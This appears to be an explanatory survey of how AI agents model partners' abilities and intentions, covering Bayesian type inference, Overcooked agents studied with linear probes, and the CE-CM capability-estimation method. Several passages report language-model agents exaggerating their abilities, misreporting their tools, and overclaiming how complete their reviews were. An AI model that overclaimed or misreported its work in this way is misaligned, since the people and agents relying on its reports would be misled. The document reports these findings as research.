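# How AI agents model the abilities and intentions of partners they work with over time

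## What a partner model is and what it is built from

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a task. Some agents are small neural networks that have learned a single cooperative game. Others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with software tools that let them write code, search files and send messages. An agent's partner is the other agent or person it shares a task with. A partner model is anything the agent stores or computes about its partner that changes its own choices. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes the general form as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, style of play or current goal. Much of the early work dealt with chess and other competitive games, so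 many researchers still call the subject "opponent modelling", even when the two agents are on the same side.

### Ability and intention

Suppose two colleagues clear a storeroom every week, and one of them always leaves the heaviest box. The reason may be capability, meaning what a partner can do if it tries, and how reliably. The colleague may have a bad back and manage to lift such a box only one time in ten. Or the reason may be intention, meaning what a partner is trying to bring about, including goals and commitments it has not stated. The colleague may dislike the work, or may have promised a manager to leave that box for a trolley. The sensible response depends on the reason. A colleague who cannot lift the box needs a different share of the work, one who dislikes the work may agree to take turns, and nobody should press one who is keeping a promise.

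*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example, a household robot whose human partner keeps leaving it the bulky objects. The paper distinguishes preferences and goals, which describe what a partner may want to do, from capabilities, which describe what it is able to do. In its mathematical model, a partner either has a capability or lacks it, and an action that needs a missing capability leaves the world unchanged. An observer who records only where the boxes are therefore cannot tell a failed lift from no attempt. Watching the attempts helps only to a degree, because it has been proved that behaviour alone cannot in general separate a partner's goals from its competence.

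### The evidence available to an agent

An agent can build a partner model from six kinds of information: the skills a partner declares, the actions it takes, the outcomes of its work, the messages it sends, reports from third parties, and the agent's own policy. The agent can use its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, as a template for the partner's.

An agent can easily obtain a partner's declared skills before they work together, and these can include abilities that the partner has had no occasion to show. But nothing ensures that the declarations are true. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents with known quality between 0.45 and 0.95 and let three of them exaggerate by 0.35 to 0.45. Giving every task to the agent with the highest claim produced an average quality of 0.55, against 0.68 for picking at random, because the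 exaggerators received all the tasks. Trusting claims did worse than chance in only ten of 36 variants of the simulation, mostly where at least three agents in ten exaggerated by a good margin. Choosing by true quality scored 0.95, but that is an upper limit, since no real agent can look up the true quality. An agent can also make a false declaration without a motive. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of how delegated work goes wrong, has a category for agents that misreport which tools and capabilities they have.

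Observed actions are harder to fake. They show what the partner does in situations that have come up, and an agent can make predictions from a simple tally of them. A tally can't predict what the partner will do in new situations. It also doesn't show why the partner acted, which is the problem in the box example. In some settings, the agent has to infer the action itself. For example, a robot footballer sees that the ball has moved from one player to another and has to work out that somebody passed it.

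Outcomes bear more directly on capability. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven language models long tasks and a tool for handing parts of them to one another. In one condition, the models could read cards with measured results. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, listed pass rates of 82% on following a company's policies (11 cases) and 55% on handling long inputs (22 cases). An agent can use counts like these to compute a posterior, the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses after taking the evidence into account. But eleven cases is a small sample, and an agent cannot tell from the counts whether a partner failed because it misread the request or because it lacked the skill.

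Messages are the most direct evidence of intention, because a partner can state its plan or reasons. A colleague who mentions the bad back settles in one sentence what weeks of watching may not. However, language models' reports often make their finished work sound better than it is. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed collections of files with planted defects. Models working alone reported 49.9% of the defects. Models required to use helper agents read more of the material and reported 69.6%, but incomplete reviews were still misleading. A partner that receives only the finished review may not learn which files nobody opened. *Babysitting AI Agents* also lists agents that rate their own output too favourably and agents that express more certainty than their evidence supports.

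An agent can learn about a partner it has never met from third parties' reports. Albrecht and Stone trace this idea to research on trust and reputation, where an early system used both direct experience and reports from others to sort agents into four grades, from very trustworthy to very untrustworthy. Such reports save the agent trial and error, but the agent also takes on the reporter's mistakes and often cannot see what the reporter saw.

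DecisionBench allows a rough comparison of three of these sources. Gao and colleagues measured how often a delegating model chose the peer with the best earlier record on the relevant skill. Given only the peers' names, models did so 14.2% of the time. Adding profiles compiled from public sources, including the developers' own claims, lowered the figure to 7.5%. The figure was 15.5% with written assessments by two outside language models and 20.8% with measured pass rates. This measure favours pass rates, because the same pass rates determine which peer counts as best. The quality of the finished tasks hardly changed across conditions, so better choices of partner did not yet lead to better work.

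An agent can also model a partner using its own policy, even though that policy isn't evidence about the partner. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that estimate another player's goal by finding the goal that would have made them act as that player just did. Each agent has a network that takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and returns probabilities for the agent's next action. The agent runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts the guessed goal ten times per move to bring the network's prediction closer to the move it saw. In one test, two agents collected coins of three colours on a small grid, and each had a secret colour. For each secret colour, the team gained the square of the number of coins collected, and it lost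 the square of the number collected in the third colour. Agents using this method clearly outscored agents that didn't estimate the other's goal.

The method is attractive because it needs very little observation. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) recommends starting by simulating oneself wherever evidence about the other agent is missing. But Tisnikar and colleagues point out that using oneself as the template assumes both agents have the same capabilities and follow the same policy. In the storeroom, a strong colleague who reasons "I would leave that box only if I did not feel like carrying it" will predictably mistake a partner's bad back for laziness.

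### Where an agent keeps the model, and for how long

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. They can encode expectations about partners in general or about partners known by name. In DecisionBench, the models that saw only a list of names had only their weights to rely on. Across the benchmark, models also handed work to peers from their own developer 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as they would by chance, a preference that those peers' records may not justify.

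A recurrent network has a second store, its hidden state, which is a list of numbers that it recalculates at every step from the previous state and the newest observation. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found information about a partner's speed in the hidden states of agents that play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. This information was absent at the first step of a game and built up as the agent worked alongside the partner.

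For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the context, the text in front of it when it produces its next output. How information gets into the context can matter as much as what the information is. When Gao and colleagues removed the pass-rate descriptions from the models' opening instructions and left only a tool for looking them up, the share of delegations that went to the best peer rose from 20.8% to 29.5%. The context ends with the session, so the agent must write anything it wants to keep to a memory file, which it reads at the start of later sessions. What it carries over is therefore limited by the quality of its notes.

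The remaining option is a separate table of numbers, such as the yes-or-no capability list of Tisnikar and colleagues. Albrecht and Stone call this kind of model explicit, because people can inspect its predictions about the other agent and different planning programs can use them. An implicit model, such as one spread through a hidden state, is part of the agent's decision-making. This may make it more efficient, but researchers have to run an experiment to find out what it contains.

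These stores suit different timescales. Within one task, speed matters most. The coin game lasts only twenty moves, so guessing the partner's goal correctly on the last move is useless. Learning across tasks requires properties that stay the same when the task changes. Tisnikar and colleagues argue that capabilities carry over better than preferences, which researchers have mostly learned from a single task for use in that task. For example, someone who cannot lift a box in the storeroom cannot lift one in the garage either, but their preference for starting with the small boxes may not apply there.

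Partners change over months. A person's injured back heals, or developers replace the language model behind an agent's name, so even independently verified scores become outdated, as Prakash points out. Albrecht and Stone listed changing behaviour among the field's open problems. A common remedy is to give recent observations more weight than old ones, but the partner model then loses information about what the partner rarely does.

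### Theory of mind and ad hoc teamwork

Theory of mind is reasoning about another agent's beliefs, goals and knowledge to explain or predict its behaviour. The term comes from psychology, where, as Cuzzolin recounts, one school holds that people form and test theories about other minds, as scientists do, and another holds that they use their own reasoning to simulate others. The agents of Raileanu and colleagues use a mechanical version of this simulation. A partner model does not have to involve theory of mind, however. For example, an agent can base its choices on a count of a partner's successful deliveries without attributing any beliefs to the partner.

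Good play does not prove that an agent tracks what another believes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose internal beliefs the experimenters could read exactly. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves improved its score against the opponent it had trained on, but its reports of opponents' beliefs stayed less accurate than a constant guess. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much stronger model though no longer new, made the best choice in 66.7% of 54 test decisions. That rose to 96.3% when the experimenters supplied the opponent's actual belief, so the model was much better at using a belief than at inferring one. Notes it wrote for itself during play did not consistently improve its predictions. The game is competitive and has only two moves, so the figures may not carry over to teamwork, but they are still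 a reason to be careful about treating success as evidence that an agent tracks beliefs.

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of working well with a partner one has not trained or planned with. Bowling and McCracken introduced it in 2005 with a robot footballer that joins an unfamiliar team. The robot has a book of possible plays and must work out from its teammates' movements which play they are running and what its own role is. In 2010, Stone and colleagues set a formal challenge to create an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) names three assumptions behind the work since then: the agents have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the learning agent cannot reprogram its teammates, and everyone shares a common objective. Teammates may also have private aims, as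 long as these do not conflict with the common objective.

The setting thus leaves out part of the storeroom problem. Partners' goals cannot conflict with the task, and the 2010 challenge covers only tasks to which every teammate can contribute. Tisnikar and colleagues relax the second restriction by treating capabilities as hidden. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the problem to language models that have not trained together or agreed on a protocol but can talk to each other in ordinary language.

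### Seven families of method

Albrecht and Stone's survey sorts the older literature into seven families. Policy reconstruction learns a rule that predicts the other agent's actions from those it has already taken. The classic case is "fictitious play", from 1951, in which each player assumes the other will keep choosing moves with the same frequencies as before. In type-based reasoning, an agent avoids most of that learning by assuming the other agent is one of several known types and inferring which one. Classification uses machine learning on past records to assign a label, such as "aggressive" or "defensive", or to estimate a quantity.

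Plan recognition infers the goal behind a series of actions and the steps still to come, usually from a library of possible plans. Most of its methods assume that the observed agent does not know it is being watched. In recursive reasoning, an agent simulates how the other agent reasons about it, to a fixed depth; one analysis of human play found an average depth of 1.5 levels. Graphical models represent the other agent's decision as a diagram of the facts that influence the decision and what the agent values. Group modelling predicts the behaviour of a whole team at once, which helps when members follow a joint plan that is hard to recognise from any one member's movements. Of the seven approaches, plan recognition comes closest to modelling intention, and none mainly models capability.

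### Bayesian updating over partner types

Type-based reasoning goes back to game theory in the 1960s and became the dominant way of identifying teammates in ad hoc teamwork. Each type is a complete rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. Designers can write the types by hand, or an agent can carry them over from earlier partners. The agent begins with a probability for each type, called the prior. After each action it applies Bayes' rule:

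P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) / P(action)

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that a partner of that type would take the observed action, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next action.

An agent might consider two types of colleague, one unable to lift a heavy box and one able but reluctant. The unable type leaves the box 90% of the time and the reluctant type 60% of the time. With no evidence for either, the agent gives each type a probability of 50%. When the colleague leaves a box, the agent multiplies 0.5 by 0.9 to get 0.45 for "unable" and 0.5 by 0.6 to get 0.30 for "reluctant", then rescales so that the two add up to 100%, which puts "unable" at 60%. A second box left behind raises it to 69% and a third to 77%. If the colleague then lifts a box, "unable"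 drops to 46%. The one lift outweighs the three boxes left behind because a lift is four times as likely from the reluctant type, while leaving a box is only 1.5 times as likely from the unable type. If both types left boxes 90% of the time, each would stay at 50% no matter how many boxes the agent saw the colleague lift or leave.

A few observations are often enough to identify a partner's type when the true type, or one close to it, is on the list. When it is not, the agent can become confident in a wrong type. Suppose the colleague has orders to leave every heavy box for the trolley, and no type on the list covers this. After ten boxes, the posterior for "unable" is 98%, even though that type is wrong. Albrecht and Stone explain that a posterior only compares the types with one another, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong. A statistical test of a single type against the record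 can show that the type is wrong, but it needs many observations. An unable colleague would leave ten boxes in a row about a third of the time, so ten are weak evidence against "unable". The chance of an unbroken run falls below 5% only at 29 boxes, which would take more than half a year at one heavy box a week. Even then, the test would show only that "unable" is a poor description, and would not reveal the orders about the trolley.

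Language models can match a partner's behaviour to a type. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) summarised the opening of an Overcooked game in words, including details such as how long the partner had stood near each station. A language model then chose among five types, using a list of typical figures for each. In three kitchens it was right 66%, 39% and 35% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. PLASTIC, an established method that uses Bayesian updating, reached 81%, 69% and 58%. When the language model also saw five similar examples from earlier games, its accuracy rose to 92%, 77% and 96%. Identifying the partner more accurately did not always lead to a higher score. In the second kitchen, the team using the language model with examples averaged 182, compared with 201 for the team using PLASTIC, although results varied a good deal between runs. The agent chose its response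 only once, right after the opening, so it could not correct a wrong classification or notice a partner that changed later in the game.

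## Kitchen agents that learn a partner's speed without being told to

RECOLLAB's language model chose from a list of five partner types, but Mon-Williams and colleagues gave their agents no such list. They trained small networks to cook with a range of partners, rewarded the networks only for progress in making soup, and then searched them for anything they had learned about the partners' abilities.

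### The kitchen and the cooks

The research version of Overcooked puts two cooks in a small grid of floor tiles, counters and pots. *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that adapt to new partners, explained to its human players that the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for a timer to reach 20, bring a dish to the pot and serve the soup. The cooks cannot stand on the same tile, so they easily block each other in a narrow kitchen. Mon-Williams and colleagues used five kitchens, none larger than five tiles by five, and divided the work into two subtasks, preparing (getting ingredients into the pot) and serving (fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering the soup).

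The agent is a recurrent network that uses a hidden state of 128 numbers to choose each action. Its weights do not change after training, so anything it has learned about its current partner has to be in the hidden state, which resets at the start of each game.

The agent learned through reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them. It received a reward for each soup delivered. For roughly the first third of training, it also received a shrinking bonus for useful steps such as putting onions in the pot. It had no component for predicting the partner and received no reward for predicting the partner accurately.

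Each partner consisted of two networks, one per subtask, which the researchers had trained and then frozen. Partners differed in their cooldowns, the number of time steps they had to wait between actions. Each subtask had its own cooldown, so a partner could be quick with ingredients and slow at serving. The cooldowns came from {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9} in training and {0, 2, 3, 8, 10} in testing. The agent's own cooldown was always 2. The agent could not observe a partner's cooldowns directly. It had an extra action that set the partner's subtask, and the partner always complied.

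### Two partners with opposite speeds

Suppose each soup takes 12 preparing actions and 12 serving actions. Partner A has a cooldown of 1 step for preparing and 9 for serving, so it acts every second step when preparing but only every tenth step when serving. Partner B has the reverse cooldowns. The agent has a cooldown of 2 for both jobs, so it acts every third step.

If A prepares and the agent serves, each soup needs 24 steps of preparing and 36 of serving. The cooks work at the same time, so the slower job limits how many soups they finish, and a game of 400 steps produces about 11. If they swap jobs, A needs 120 steps to serve each soup and the game produces about three. With B the results are reversed, so B should serve. An agent that always made its partner prepare would average seven soups across the two partners, while one that worked out which partner it had could get close to 11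 with both.

The agent's own speed also affects how much a partner helps. Working alone in this example, the agent would need 72 steps per soup, so a well-placed partner doubles the output. If it could act at every step, it would need only 24 steps alone, and handing the ingredients to A would save no time. In training, Mon-Williams and colleagues found that faster agents settled on a way of playing that ignored the partner's traits, while slower ones struggled to learn the game at all, so the researchers chose a cooldown of 2.

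### New partners, changed partners and invisible partners

The researchers compared the agent with a network that had no memory and with a recurrent network trained with only one partner. They tested all three with eight combinations of partner speeds in the five kitchens, using ten random seeds. The agent trained with varied partners earned more reward and produced soup faster than the other two. Its partners also spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at. Cooldowns of 2 and 3 appear in both the training and test sets, so the agent had already seen some of the test speeds. The researchers trained each kind of agent five times per kitchen and kept only the best run, so the results don't show how reliably the training produces agents this good.

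In a second experiment, the agent's partner changed in the middle of a game. Games lasted 600 steps, and in training each had a 50% chance of a switch at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the tests, the partner always changed at step 300, from one that was quick at preparing to one that was quick at serving. In all three kitchens tested, soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing to mostly serving. With the figures from the worked example, an agent that made this change at once would finish about 17 soups, compared with about 11 for one that kept the old allocation. Because some training games included switches, the experiment does not show how an agent trained without them would cope.

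In the third experiment the agent could not see its partner, only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. It could still notice, for example, whether it was holding soup after trying to fill a bowl. The partners only prepared ingredients, and they differed in how often they took a random action instead of a sensible one. The blind agent averaged 9.43 soups per game with six new partners, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. The new partners acted at random either 0 to 10% or 90 to 100% of the time, so the agent only had to tell very good partners from nearly useless ones.

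### Reading the hidden state with a linear probe

To find out what the hidden states contained, Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's internal numbers, while the network itself stays unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining neural networks, gives the general form:

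ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of internal numbers, W and b are weights that the researchers fit to labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. A linear probe can do little more than add up weighted numbers, so if it succeeds, the information was already in h in a form that is easy to extract.

The researchers recorded hidden states from games with 46 partners in five kitchens, using 20 seeds for each combination, for a total of 4,600 games for each kind of agent. They averaged the hidden states up to a given time step and trained a separate probe to predict the partner's speed at each subtask. They trained the probes on 16 of the 20 seeds and tested them on the other four, so the tests used new games with the same partners. The paper shows the accuracies only as curves. At the start of a game, the probes were no more accurate than probes trained on random numbers. As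 the game went on, they became most accurate for the agent that had trained with varied partners.

A successful probe does not by itself show that the agent uses the information. A fast partner fills the pots sooner, and a hidden state that summarises recent events will carry traces of this whether or not they affect what the agent does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of one such network still identified the tense of new sentences 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe of a network trained on mixed tenses did no better. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with.

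Probes can also miss information that matters. In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested what each part did by replacing its internal numbers. Replacing some parts in the middle layers changed the answer, even though probes found little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could detect the count in parts that no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a probe that uses a language model's internal numbers to detect whether a statement is true. The features that best matched the probe were not necessarily the ones driving the model's behaviour, and the paper concludes that researchers have to intervene on the network to find out which features do.

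In the kitchen, the agent's behaviour is the best evidence that it uses what it has learned about its partner. It gave partners more of the work they were fast at, and it reversed the allocation after the switch. The network without memory matched partners to subtasks less well, which suggests that the full agent's memory of its partner affects its choices. But Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the hidden state to see whether the allocation would change, so the pattern the probe found may not be the one the agent acts on. As a related test, they suggest starting a game with the hidden state from an earlier game with the same partner to see whether the agent adapts sooner.

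### Influence over the partner

The study's main finding comes from a recurrent agent that the researchers trained with the full range of partners but without the action that sets the partner's subtask. The partner changed subtask halfway through, so the agent could observe both speeds. Probes recovered much less about the partner's speed from this agent's hidden states than from those of the agent that could assign subtasks, and less even than from those of the agent trained with a single partner.

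This makes sense if training preserves mainly the information that improves decisions. In the worked example, knowing that A serves slowly is worth about eight soups to an agent that decides who serves, and much less to one that doesn't. Part of the gap may also arise because an agent that assigns the work can try its partner at both jobs early on, while an agent that can't assign work has to wait for the subtask to change.

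The experiment with invisible partners suggests that an agent can benefit from learning about its partner even when it doesn't assign the partner's work. Those partners had only one job, but the agent could still take over more of the cooking when its partner was erratic. The benefit probably depends on whether the agent's best action changes with what its partner can do.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, found a similar dependence on the task. In their game, four agents score by predicting one another's actions. When all four learned together, recurrent agents that received no observations still scored 8.9, against 10.0 for those that could observe their neighbours, because the group had settled into a routine that didn't require observation. Replacing two of the four with unfamiliar partners that followed fixed rules cut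 the scores to 4.6 and 4.8. The researchers then trained new agents with partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point, so that no agreed routine could work. Recurrent networks learned to predict these partners, while networks without memory did worse. The recurrent networks' hidden states also became more strongly correlated with their actions. This measure comes closer than a probe to showing that an agent uses its memory, because it relates the memory to the agent's actions.

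### Looking for a partner's intention

The kitchen agents did not need to model their partners' intentions. The partners accepted every assignment, shared the goal of making soup and followed fixed policies, unlike partners that adapt to each other during the game, so only their speed or competence was uncertain. To the agents, a partner that paused for nine steps because it wanted to leave the work to someone else would look exactly like one with a cooldown of 9. An agent that kept an explicit list of capabilities, as Tisnikar and colleagues' agents do in the same game, could not tell the two apart either.

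Three of the same researchers later studied agents whose goals could differ. In the game used by Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, two agents gather fruit, and one may want apples while the other wants oranges. They compared agents with and without a component trained to predict the teammate's actions. The component helped most when the teammate's goals were hidden. It raised the average return by 142.6% when the agent received no signal of those goals, 95.2% when the signal was very noisy, and 5.5% when it was fairly clear. The kitchen agents had no such explicit training in prediction.

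Some researchers who use Overcooked also train agents directly to recognize a partner's intentions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a separate network on labelled intentions, such as picking up an onion. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) predicts a partner's intention when the agent can see only the nearby part of the kitchen. Its method did better than the alternatives tested, in the one kitchen used.

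In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents learn to represent each other's intentions without such labels. Three agents had to cover one landmark each, and a linear probe was trained to predict from one agent's network which landmark another would end up covering. It was right 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The longer journal version (2022) reports 55 to 80%. Probes trained on the agents' raw observations did clearly worse, so the networks had made the information easier to read. The journal version also notes that an agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, not which landmark each of the others will cover.

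Agents trained in the standard way also had trouble with unfamiliar partners. In one run, an agent strongly favoured one of the three landmarks. When two partners with fixed destinations left that landmark free, the team covered all three in 78% of games. When they left one of the others free, the figure was 5% or 2%, depending on which. The probe results come from a variant that shuffled the agents' order in every game. It succeeded in only about 40% of games, with little difference between familiar and fixed partners.

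Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went beyond probing with an agent that played Sokoban, a single-player puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers could use probes to read from the agent's hidden state where it was going to move and push boxes. They then added the probes' patterns to the hidden state to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. This worked in 90 to 99% of attempts for the agent's own path and 56 to 81% for a box's path, depending on the layer. Random patterns worked at most 34% of the time. The agent was therefore acting on the plans the probes had found, although these were its own plans rather than a partner's.

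A blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*, applies the method to a partner. Two agents head for separate goals at the ends of three corridors. Neither knows the other's goal, and they lose points if they collide. At the start, a probe on one agent's hidden state identified the other's corridor at about chance level, with an F1 score of 0.344, where 1 is perfect. By step five the score was 0.903, although by then the partner's position may have largely revealed its corridor. When the author added the probe's pattern for a corridor to the hidden state, the agent's next action became slightly more or less likely, but its longer-run behaviour stayed the same. The author thinks the probe most likely found a different pattern from the one the agent acts on. Both agents also ran on the same network, so the apparent knowledge of a partner may be a by-product of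 the shared weights, and the author plans to train the agents separately.

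## Inferring what a partner cannot do from several shared tasks

A kitchen agent lost what it had learned about its partner at the end of each game, when its hidden state reset. Tisnikar and colleagues instead studied a robot that does a series of different tasks with the same partner and should know more about that partner each time. Their method, CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models), keeps an explicit list of what the partner can do, revises it after each task and uses it to plan the next one. The robot does not have to train with a population of partners first.

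### A list of yes-or-no abilities

The list is a capability vector, c = (c₁, ..., c_D). Each entry is 1 if the partner has that capability and 0 if not, and D is the number of capabilities the designers chose to distinguish. In TidyUP, the first of the two test settings, a person and a robot tidy a five-room home. The vector has 20 entries, which cover whether the person can go to each room and pick up, put down and wash things there.

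An action that needs a missing capability leaves the state unchanged. Such actions stay among the partner's options because the same action may work in one place and not in another. For example, a person might be able to put a plate down in the kitchen but not in the bedroom. Each vector therefore defines its own version of the task, and a planner can work out the best division of labour for that version.

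### Simulating and comparing

When the team finishes a task, the robot has a record of the states the task went through, such as where each object was at each step. It draws a candidate vector at random and asks the planner how a team with those capabilities would have done the same task. It then measures the distance L between the predicted record, τ_c, and the observed one, τ_obs, and keeps the candidate if the two are close enough:

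L(τ_c, τ_obs) < ε

In TidyUP, each state is a set of true-or-false facts, and L is the Jaccard distance, the share of facts in either record that are not in both. The threshold ε is 0.24, and the robot tests 500 candidates after every task.

Statisticians call this approach approximate Bayesian computation. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the observed behaviour under each candidate, which Tisnikar and colleagues consider impractical to compute when a planner produces the behaviour. They instead simulate the behaviour under each candidate and use a pass-or-fail test to compare it with what was observed.

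The robot puts the candidates it has kept from all tasks so far into one pool. Its belief that the partner has capability i is the share of the pool with that capability:

β(cᵢ) = (kept candidates with cᵢ = 1) / (all kept candidates)

If the share is above one half, the robot treats the capability as present. It uses the resulting vector to plan the next task for both agents but carries out only its own part. Because the robot averages each capability separately, it can arrive at a vector it never drew. This is useful in TidyUP, where 20 capabilities allow more than a million vectors.

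### An example with three abilities and two tasks

Suppose a robot shares the storeroom with a colleague and tracks whether the colleague can lift heavy boxes, climb the ladder and drive the trolley. The vector 011 describes a colleague who cannot lift but can climb and drive. The colleague is faster than the robot, so the best joint plan gives the colleague every job they can do and leaves the rest to the robot. To keep the arithmetic simple, the robot tries each of the eight possible vectors once per task instead of drawing them at random.

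In the first task, a heavy box has to go on the top shelf, which takes both lifting and climbing, and some crates have to go out by trolley. The robot shelves the box and the colleague drives the trolley. In the second task, a light box has to come down from the top shelf, and the colleague climbs up to get it.

| Vector (lift, climb, drive) | Task 1: predicted to shelve the box / drive | Fits? | Task 2: predicted to climb | Fits? |
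|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | robot / robot | no | robot | no |
| 001 | robot / colleague | yes | robot | no |
| 010 | robot / robot | no | colleague | yes |
| 011 | robot / colleague | yes | colleague | yes |
| 100 | robot / robot | no | robot | no |
| 101 | robot / colleague | yes | robot | no |
| 110 | colleague / robot | no | colleague | yes |
| 111 | colleague / colleague | no | colleague | yes |

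The first task rules out five vectors and leaves 001, 011 and 101. All three include driving, but only one includes lifting and only one includes climbing. The robot therefore assigns a 33% probability each to lifting and climbing, and its estimate is 001, a colleague who can only drive. This estimate is more pessimistic than the evidence requires. The task showed that the colleague cannot both lift and climb, but separate percentages for each capability cannot represent that.

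For the second task, the robot therefore plans to climb the ladder itself. CE-CM assumes that a partner who knows better will correct the robot, so the colleague climbs instead. Four vectors fit this correction, but only 011 fits both tasks.

A method that strictly eliminated candidates would now leave only 011. CE-CM gives the same estimate with less confidence, because its pool contains every vector that passed either task, making seven entries with 011 counted twice. Five of the seven include climbing, five include driving and three include lifting, which gives beliefs of 71%, 71% and 43%. The belief in driving has dropped from 100% without any evidence against it, because the second task didn't involve the trolley and vectors could pass with or without driving.

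Pooling has an advantage over strict elimination when the partner's abilities change. After an injury, for example, strict elimination might leave no vector that fits both the old tasks and the new ones. The pool never empties, and its averages shift as new entries are added.

### Results in the home and the kitchen

In TidyUP, the simulated person came in two versions. The less capable one could go anywhere but could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The more capable one could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. The researchers ran sequences of five tasks 20 times and measured the share of entries in the vector that the robot got wrong. For both versions, the error was close to zero within five tasks. A cautious robot that recognized a capability only after seeing the person use it learned more slowly, and one that assumed the person could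 do everything never learned.

Better estimates also improved the teamwork. At first the person had to correct about 75% of the robot's actions. By the end, the more capable person corrected less than 30% and the less capable one less than 5%. The less capable person probably made fewer corrections because their limits left fewer ways to divide the work. Some of the remaining corrections changed only the order of the jobs. The robot's plan for who should do what overlapped with the person's by more than 75% for the more capable person and more than 95% for the less capable one.

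The second setting was a version of Overcooked in which agents choose whole steps such as "get tomato" or "deliver". The vector had ten entries, and there were three partner types: one who could not handle vegetables, one who could not cut or deliver, and one who could not handle plates or deliver. After five tasks, the error was between 0.18 and 0.20, or about two wrong entries out of ten. As the paper describes them, the first and third types each lack three capabilities, so a robot that assumed a fully capable partner would have an error of 0.30 with either.

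Knowing the partner's abilities helped less with coordination here. The robot gave its partners far fewer jobs they could not do, and its plans for four new combinations of kitchen and recipe contained more feasible actions than those of a robot that assumed full ability. But for two of the three types, partners corrected about the same share of its actions as before. Two cooks with the same abilities can make a salad in several equally good ways, and the capability vector does not indicate which one the partner intends.

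The researchers also changed the partner after five tasks, from the type that could not cut or deliver to the type that could not handle plates or deliver. The robot's error fell to about 0.1 for the new partner. The change was fairly small, since neither partner could deliver.

### People who cook in different ways

Tisnikar and colleagues then had 15 people each play 15 games of Overcooked with a computer-controlled assistant called Robbie. This gave 225 records, 75 for each type of limitation. The limitations were artificial, set by an on-screen list of actions the participant was not allowed to take. The screen also showed what Robbie was about to do, so that the participant could overrule it. The researchers ran their method on the records afterwards, so Robbie did not adapt to the participants while they played.

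CE-CM did badly, with errors of 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46 for the three types, when tossing a coin for each entry would give about 0.5. It failed because it compared what a person did with a single best plan. In some games all the participants followed much the same strategy, but their strategies varied greatly with a three-vegetable recipe in two of the kitchens. Even with the correct vector, the planner's best plan usually differed from what the person had done, so the robot rejected that vector. It typically kept fewer than ten candidates per task and often had nothing to update its belief with.

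CE-CM-Div, the extended version, gives each candidate more than one chance. The planner produces a set Δ of up to 50 different plans that a team with those capabilities might follow, and the candidate passes if any one of them is close enough to the record:

min L(τ, τ_obs) ≤ ε, taken over all τ in Δ

A plan counts as different only if at least 35% of its states are absent from each of the other plans in the set. With this change, the method had accumulated 120 to 175 candidates after five tasks, and the errors fell to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27.

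CE-CM-Div scores much better than CE-CM, but still not well. For the first and third types, its score is about the same as that of a robot that assumes everyone can do everything. CE-CM-Div is still more useful, because it can identify some real limitations, though it also infers some that don't exist, while a robot with that assumption never identifies any. The comparison with human data included only the two versions of CE-CM.

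A more lenient test also accepts more wrong candidates, since a vector with the wrong capabilities has up to 50 plans that might resemble the record. The researchers found that requiring moderate difference between plans worked best. With too little, the set didn't cover the ways people actually play, and with too much, it lost informative plans. Producing many plans per candidate also takes more computing time.

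### Does the partner know what both agents can do?

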